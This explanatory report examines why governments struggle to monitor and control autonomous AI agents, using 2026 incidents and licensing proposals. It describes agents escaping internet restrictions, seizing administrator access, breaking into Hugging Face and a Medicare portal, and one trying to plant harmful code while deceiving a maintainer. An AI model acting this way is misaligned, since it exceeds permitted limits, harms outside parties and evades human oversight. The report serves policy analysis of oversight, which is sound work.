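# Why states struggle to monitor and control autonomous AI systems, and what oversight would require

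## What it means for a state to monitor and control an autonomous AI system

State oversight of an AI system is a government's ability to learn what the system does, judge it, and have it changed or stopped. This is harder with AI agents, which are AI models that are given tools and a goal and then choose and carry out a series of actions themselves. Private companies build and run most of the capable agents, often outside the countries those agents affect. Several control incidents occurred in 2026. A control incident is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that exceeds the limits of its task or breaches human oversight. In some of these incidents, agents broke into outside computer systems before anyone responsible noticed.

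Suppose an online shop in Lyon discovers that it has charged some customers twice. An employee describes the fault to an agent and gives it access to the shop's code, payment records and a command line. The agent searches the records for a pattern, opens the payment code, changes a few lines and runs the shop's tests. One test fails, so the agent changes the lines again and submits the repair. Software around the model, known as a scaffold, carries out each action and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next action. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers once and waits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise defines an agent by its ability to plan and act towards a goal over many iterations, but leaves open where an advanced assistant ends and an agent begins.

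The organisation that trained the model is the developer, and the shop, which runs the agent, is the operator. One company can be both, as in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company before releasing it to the public or without releasing it at all.

An AI system's autonomy is how long, and over how wide a range of actions, it works without a human choosing or approving each step. The employee in Lyon might approve every command, only the finished repair, or nothing at all, and the model would be the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and ranks five levels of it by what is left for the user to do, from directing the work to only observing it. Autonomy is at present a matter of degree, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no fully autonomous agents in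 operation.

Monitoring means observing what a system does, either as it acts or from records afterwards. Control is the ability to prevent, interrupt or undo its actions. The shop can prevent some mistakes by withholding access to the payment records, interrupt others by halting the program, and undo a bad repair by restoring yesterday's code. However, an operator cannot always undo what a system has done. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes to stored code an operator can reverse, with an agent that issues commands to an industrial chemical process. It also describes how control changes as an operator grants more autonomy, moving from supervision during the act to rules set beforehand, and finally to delegated authority. An outside inspector of a highly autonomous agent would therefore have to examine the rules, because nobody approved the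 individual steps.

### How a model gets from training to use

A frontier model is a general-purpose model with capabilities at or near the highest of its time. To make one, a developer first runs a vast quantity of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them gradually until the network predicts the next piece of text well. This takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing work that engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer then gives the model tasks and adjusts the parameters again to favour outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, which is one source of opacity, meaning that an overseer cannot tell why a system acts as it does or what it will do next.

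Testing comes next, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting outside systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such process. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, picks a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, launches six independent runs on each task in a larger set, and then has people review the runs whose scores may have come from a trick. The process takes at least one to two weeks. After testing, a developer may keep the model's parameters on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Internal deployment may begin before either kind of release, so a model can be in use before the public knows it exists.

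### The chain of oversight

A government learns what an autonomous AI system is doing only indirectly. Information passes from the system to its operator, then to the company responsible, then to a regulator, and finally to ministers. Orders pass back along the same chain.

Each link can lose or delay information. The agent in Lyon leaves a log of its commands and perhaps a chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. Overseers can read the chain of thought, but it may not show everything that drives the agent's actions. The employee may not read either record. The shop may tell the developer nothing unless something breaks, and the developer reports to a regulator what the law requires or what it chooses to share. When the developer runs the agent itself, the first links are a research team and its managers, and the state has less access to the facts because there is no outside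 customer to complain.

Even when a developer cooperates with an inspection, much of the evidence may not reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as an independent auditor, an outside body that examines a developer's models or safeguards and reports on them. It had data on training, compute and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the faster pace to internal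 models, one of which had finished training in July, more than three months before the public report appeared on 5 November.

Anthropic's reason for deleting the data was that it could speed up other developers, which is a real drawback of publishing it. That reason is weaker for withholding the data from an official bound to secrecy. But METR was there by invitation, and a government that relied on the published report would have seen only what the public saw.

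### To see, to stop, to compel

Oversight draws on three powers, and a state can have one without the others. The power to see lets it obtain the facts about what a system does. The power to stop lets it halt the system or block its actions, for instance by cutting its network connection. The power to compel lets it force a company, under threat of penalty, to take actions such as handing over records or withdrawing a model.

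France could compel the shop in Lyon to switch off its agent but be unable to make a developer in California disclose its test results. A country that hosts a data centre could cut the electricity without knowing which of the thousands of computing jobs inside was dangerous. An agency with excellent technical staff might recognise a danger but have no legal authority to act.

An operator's loss of control over an AI system differs from a state's. A company may have complete logs and a working off-switch for a system that harms people in a country whose courts and inspectors cannot reach the company. In that case the company has control and the state does not. In principle, a government could also have full legal authority over a company that cannot carry out its orders because it has lost control of its own agent. Better engineering would help with the second problem but do almost nothing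 for the first, which depends on law, diplomacy and bargaining power.

Many governments feel weakest in their bargaining power with large AI firms. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, cite a French government commission which judged that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched". They also note that governments want sovereignty over AI, which sets them against these firms, but want to exercise sovereignty through AI, which requires the same firms' infrastructure.

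### How far autonomy has grown

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent it fits a curve to the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the first paper on the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

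| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

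The first four rows give METR's values from January 2026, before its March correction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) both report the estimate in the last row. That estimate's interval reflects the difficulty of measuring the newest models, which solve nearly every task in the set, leaving few that could show their limit. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The full title of its newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also refers to the difficulty of measurement.

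Equal multiples on the scale also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Much of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the twelvefold rise in the following year, which falls outside it, probably marks the larger gain.

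According to METR, the horizons in the table measure the difficulty of a task, not the time agents spend working alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The horizons also don't measure how well agents handle ordinary work, where instructions are vague and results can't be scored by machine. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from two developers to argue that at 80% reliability, agents manage real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

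OpenAI's published figures look less modest by a lower standard. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. The large gap between Naam's reading and METR's matters less to an overseer than to a forecaster, because an agent that fails at half its tasks still acts throughout all of them, and the overseer most needs to catch the failures.

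A capable AI system becomes autonomous only when people let it act on its own, and people at OpenAI are quickly doing so. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports from the company's data that the agent work done per researcher each calendar day grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Researchers running that many agents are unlikely to be approving every step.

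### An older dilemma, and what autonomy adds

Governments had trouble steering new technologies long before AI. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, gave the standard account of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their firms and habits around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended careful trial and error, in which designs stay flexible, mistakes do little damage, and development moves no faster than people can learn.

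Autonomy makes it even harder for states to understand AI systems. People normally learn what a technology does by using it for a long time, but an agent's behavior depends on the goal, tools and environment that each operator gives it, and the underlying model soon changes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after its predecessor. What a regulator learns about one model may not apply to the next.

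An AI system can now become entrenched before it is released. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical and the 101 respondents all worked at one company, but their answers suggest that developers already depend on the technology inside their own companies, where states can observe its use least.

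Agents weaken trial and error more than any other method of control, because it depends on mistakes staying roughly where they are until someone finds them, and an agent can keep acting on its mistake in the meantime. In one respect, agents are easier to govern than, say, a motorway network, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. Open-weight models lack this advantage, and even with hosted models, a state has it only if it can compel the developer to act.

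### Four views and five questions

Views on what states should do fall broadly into four groups. Some people think governments must themselves inspect and license the developers of frontier models. Others want independent auditors to inspect the developers and governments to supervise the auditors. A third group thinks existing laws and institutions can cope with some adaptation. The most restrictive view is that governments must limit development until someone can show that control is possible.

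Five questions divide them:

- Can an overseer find out what a system is doing, when even its developer cannot fully explain it?
- Can anyone intervene in time, given how much faster agents act than institutions decide?
- How much do private ownership and foreign location put out of a state's reach?
- Do the chips and data centres on which frontier models run give states a lasting point of control?
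- What would capable oversight take in people, access and legal powers, and how much of that do states have?

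## Three incidents in 2026: who noticed, and how long it took

In June and July 2026, AI agents in three sets of tests acted on outside computer systems that nobody had told them to touch. OpenAI ran the agents in two cases, and the British government did in the third. The dates when people noticed each incident and when they told anyone else are now public.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The main model in the tests was one OpenAI had built for internal research and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. OpenAI's technical report on what followed begins two months earlier, in May.

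On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Four days later another agent that was also missing a file left a note where other agents could read it, asking for the file. Others found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody had planned. By 26 May agents had got past the restrictions and reached the internet, partly by using what they had read there. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

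A month later the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A security tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. The responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests and saw that agents were using the infrastructure as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July and set off a second alert. This time responders recognised the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

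OpenAI spent 5 and 6 July closing the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route. One team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about it or understand its importance.

Alerts from a test of hacking ability are easy to discount, since the agents in such a test are supposed to attack something. That may explain the decision of 27 June, but it explains less well the restart on 7 July, two days after OpenAI had found agents in control of part of its own infrastructure. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

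Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, expecting to find material that would help with their test. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle the site's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from one such process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour together with the research group Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

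Hugging Face noticed first and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded only then that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

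Hugging Face might well have used that server name to trace the attack to OpenAI by itself. OpenAI's discovery depended more on chance. The alert of 19 July concerned something the agents did later to OpenAI's own systems that had no part in the attack. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI would have had no alert to follow up that day.

OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after investigating the alert, but shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work involving that family of research models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family.

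### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes totals and trends through a web portal used mostly by researchers. Before dawn on Friday 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into that portal. It was still 18 June in California, so some accounts give that date. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, has used them to reconstruct the government's side of the story.

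OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal evaluation. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the Medicare portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public material, without OpenAI or Services Australia noticing.

The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened three weeks after the Medicare breach, led OpenAI to search its records of billions of training and evaluation runs for other misbehaviour. That search uncovered the Medicare breach, which the company's security team had documented by 12 August. OpenAI has agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

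Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A month is hard to defend, even though a company should be sure a break-in happened before reporting it to a government. Services Australia confirmed the weakness over a weekend, within about four days of reading OpenAI's message, though it had been told where to look. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the message came. If that is right, OpenAI met a senior minister after documenting the finding and did not formally tell him about it.

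The message, an email about a "security vulnerability", arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. That was 83 days after the breach by the Australian calendar, or 84 counting from 18 June. Nobody read it until the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, when the agency's cybersecurity team found it in what the documents call a daily sweep. On 15 September the team confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline at 6 p.m., 88 days after the agent broke in.

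Gallagher's senior advisers learned of the breach on 17 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. So did Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in the year. Someone in Gallagher's office had asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute. The agency's head of information security answered that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying and fixing the problem.

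Officials had rated the incident "low" in impact, which probably slowed its handling. The rating was correct by the usual measure, which is damage to data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the information it accessed as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But the rating did not account for what mattered most to ministers once they knew, that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system without instruction. OpenAI's email also referred to a vulnerability, which made it easier for the agency to treat the matter as a routine fault.

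By 18 September the minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did, and Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The government had learned of the breach from OpenAI and now also depended on the company for the timing of the announcement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

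### The UK Institute's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It was running the agents itself in this incident, so officials did not have to wait for a company to inform them. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations on the internet.

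Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models produced none in a combined 44 runs. These shares should not be treated as rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, since some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

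In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the Institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the attempt on the software project. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, with automated scanning and by hand, to see what else had happened.

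Before that hour, agents had been approaching strangers from a government computer for about three days. AISI says the alert came from general security monitoring after the fact because it had built nothing to monitor this test as it ran. It has since begun adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and is reviewing earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody caught.

The British team stopped everything after finding that an agent was targeting a stranger's software project. Having people who could stop the agents in the same building does not by itself explain the quick response. OpenAI's responders were just as close to their agents on 27 June and understood much of what they were seeing, but they judged that the run could continue.

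### The intervals compared

| Case | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI recognises its agents' role, 20 July | about 55 days |
| Hugging Face | Alert after which staff let the run continue, 27 June | OpenAI recognises its agents' role, 20 July | 23 days |
| Hugging Face | Intrusion begins, 11 July | Hugging Face announces an incident, 16 July | 5 days |
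| Hugging Face | Intrusion begins, 11 July | OpenAI recognises its agents' role, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has an internal record, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Medicare portal | Internal record, by 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Medicare portal | Email arrives, 10 September | Agency staff see it, 11 September | 35½ hours |
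| Medicare portal | Email arrives, 10 September | Portal goes offline, 15 September | over 5½ days |
| Medicare portal | Email arrives, 10 September | Prime Minister's office knows, 19 September | 9 days |
| UK Institute | First unsanctioned action, 25 July | Security alert, 28 July | about 3 days |
| UK Institute | Security alert, 28 July | All runs stopped | within 1 hour |

In all three cases, the operator took longer to understand what had happened than to start stopping it or, in the Medicare case, to report it. Each incident was discovered in a different way. Hugging Face's staff found an intruder in their systems, OpenAI searched old records, and the UK Institute's security team followed up strange network traffic. No one caught the agents through monitoring designed to watch what agents do, the kind that might have cut the delay to minutes.

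The Institute took three days to notice its incident and OpenAI took 54, but the Institute had an easier task. It had 122 runs to watch and could read every one. OpenAI had billions to search, and one visit to a statistics website does not stand out among them. A government that ran agents on OpenAI's scale might be no faster.

The intervals probably also understate the usual delay, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. The Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone looked, and it might still be unnoticed if a different set of agents had not attacked Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many other breaches remain undiscovered.

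### Limited harm, reduced safeguards

None of the three incidents did much damage. OpenAI's customers lost no data in the Hugging Face intrusion, Marles called the effect of the Medicare breach relatively minor, and the UK agents' most serious attempts failed. This was partly luck. AISI notes that in several instances harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

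The agents also ran under conditions that the public never encounters. The models that attacked Hugging Face lacked the cyber safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products, and the Medicare agent was also an internal one without the usual safeguards. The UK Institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately given its agents open internet access. Those agents did not escape from their sandboxes, as Scientific American also stresses. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even with correct instructions. The Institute is still unsure how far the agents understood that the people they approached were real.

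So the incidents provide little evidence of how often a released product would do such things, and they may overstate how long it could do them undetected. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The company is judging its own safeguards, but the claim is plausible because it had removed some of the layers meant to detect such behavior.

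A state rule that took effect when a model went on sale would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. That model was never meant for release, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it.

### What Australia has done since

On the day Albanese announced the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a rapid review of how the government prepares for and responds to cyber incidents involving AI. It worked with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, among others. According to the department's *Terms of Reference*, the reviewers were to make recommendations on what AI firms must report and to whom, how news of an incident should travel within government, whether existing offences and penalties suffice, and how to protect departments' systems.

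Some repairs came sooner. The government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026), and Gallagher asked for the Medicare statistics to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee and set out new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

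On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published them without the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, citing the Guardian. Any conclusions the reviewers reached about how the government handled the breach are therefore still not public.

The recommendation most relevant to delay asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents that agents cause. It creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, describes the reporting as a coming requirement, alongside a new AI safety regulator. National standards due by the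 end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies must notify the government, and dedicated AI safety legislation may follow in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, but the government has not said what the deadline will be.

How much a reporting deadline helps depends on when it starts. Of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of it, at least 29 while OpenAI kept the finding to itself, and 9 inside the Australian government. A deadline that starts when the developer knows would shorten only the second period. If the law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August, Services Australia would have had its email by 15 August, 57 days after the agent broke in. To shorten that delay much further, a state would have to require developers to look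 for breaches, by watching their agents as they run or by searching the records soon afterwards.

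## The view that governments must inspect and license developers themselves

Some people want governments to inspect frontier developers directly and to be able to refuse them permission to train or release a model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have the model, and that copies spread fast. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, users posted the parameters publicly within a week.

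The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that "self-regulation is unlikely to provide sufficient protection", but it proposed licences only for the riskiest activities and said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. It suggested that licensing development as well as release might be useful, because companies use models internally first and may never release some of them. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that had not been released.

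The idea gained support after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* compared the task to approving medicines. Two Wharton business school professors preferred the example of bank supervision. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), quotes their view that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval", and they think the same of the leading AI companies. US Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

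*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay on the news site Common Dreams, argues that the state has to act before a catastrophe because nobody could pay for one on the scale that Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly describes to investors. By contrast, the law can let a chemical plant operate because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims of an explosion. The essay adds that "licensing did not destroy the pharmaceutical, aviation, or nuclear industries; it made them safer."

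That argument supports checks before release, but private auditors could carry them out. The case for using officials instead is that they have more independence and authority. Private evaluators sign contracts with the companies they judge, a conflict of interest that a California lawmaker raises in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They also cannot order anyone to stop. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills (2025) sets a demanding test for giving officials such discretion, which he thinks frontier AI passes: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

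### How a licence would work

LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that a full licensing regime in the United States would almost certainly need a new law. The proposals differ, but together they cover everything from the first training run to the withdrawal of a licence.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers can estimate that number before training, so officials would know which models to examine before anyone knew what those models could do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that only Congress could approve a change to the definition.

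In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training-compute thresholds soon go out of date because a system's abilities increasingly depend on its scaffolding and on the compute used to run it. They would regulate large developers as companies instead. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed rules combine both tests. The rules would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A company-based test suits internal deployment better because it can also cover an unreleased model that falls below the compute threshold.

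Before training, the developer would have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents, and had assessed the risks of the planned run. Before release, it would have to show what dangerous abilities the finished model had and how reliably the model did what people intended. The Common Dreams essay also proposes requiring insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the model might plausibly do.

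Officials would then check the evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives this job to the Department of Energy, which could demand code, training data and the model's parameters. ControlAI, a campaign group, prefers a regulator funded by fees from the companies it licenses. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the lessons of nuclear and financial regulation, describes how examiners might work. They would start with the developer's process for managing risk and investigate further where an answer seemed doubtful, for instance by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. They could also read logs and chains of thought, and test a version of the model without its trained refusals.

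The conditions would depend on what the examiners found. Under Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, a developer could freely release a model without severe risks. If the examiners were uncertain about the risks, the developer might release the model under close monitoring for, say, 12 months. If a model had both dangerous and safe uses, its developer might have to check customers' identities, limit how they could retrain the model and monitor what they did with it. A developer could not release a model if nobody could adequately reduce its severe risks. ControlAI would add bans on certain abilities, and automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase a licensed model's capabilities.

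After approval, new evidence such as an incident report would prompt another assessment. The regulator could then order changes, impose fines or suspend the licence. Under the Common Dreams essay's proposal, an order to pause training or deployment would override any contract for computing power. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so it would have a strong financial reason to resist a pause.

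A suspension would also work only if the developer could carry it out. OpenAI found a stray running copy of a related model nine days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A licence could reasonably require a developer to keep a current list of every running copy.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Supporters of public inspection point to nuclear power and banking, where American officials already monitor individual sites or companies continuously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) typically has two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, according to ABC 17 News. They check, among other things, that valves close, water pumps work and the plant could withstand an earthquake. Supervisors in both industries can demand almost any company document, attend internal meetings and question staff. When a resident inspector finds a serious fault, the NRC can order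 repairs or suspend the plant's licence.

Inspectors on site can still miss a dangerous fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner run the reactor several weeks past the date it had set for inspecting the lid. The commission's inspector general later found that concern for the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

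Bank examiners may object to a risky practice even if no rule forbids it. In 2014, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important banking groups. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) describes how examiners' powers grew. After 1863, federal examiners could formally punish a national bank only by closing it, which was often too drastic. In 1966 Congress let federal bank regulators order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI regulator that could only punish a company by withdrawing its main model would probably hesitate to do so for anything short of a disaster.

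These powers did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks in the spring of 2023. Tarullo reports that supervision of the three had fallen short for several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. A Plebe's Site cites bank failures like these as an argument against putting examiners inside AI companies. These three failures are weaker evidence against dedicated teams than the blog suggests, because none of the banks was among the country's ten largest and only eight groups receive the fullest supervision.

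Tarullo's explanation is more troubling for supporters because it also applies to dedicated teams. Senior officials struggle to check what examiners do inside an opaque bank, so they standardise the work, which can discourage examiners from using their judgement. An AI regulator would have the same problem with a technology that is harder to understand than a bank's accounts.

AI examiners would also lack the agreed measures of risk that their counterparts use, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. The essay on continuous supervision cites this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems right, but it would make a refusal harder to defend in court. The small number of companies is an advantage, since the essay counts three to six American frontier developers, compared with 54 nuclear plants.

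Both models depend on governments that want inspection to work. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes 2025 executive orders that put the NRC's rule-making under White House oversight and required faster licensing. The NRC's staff have since proposed fewer inspections, according to E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, though officials say the resident inspectors would stay. Tarullo cites a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by 30%.

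### Capture by the inspected companies

Critics say regulators end up serving the companies they inspect, a problem known as capture. Some officials hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, and others come to share the outlook of the people they meet every day. The essay on continuous supervision concedes that this approach makes capture worse, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret. In AI, the shortage of experts outside the industry adds to the problem. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

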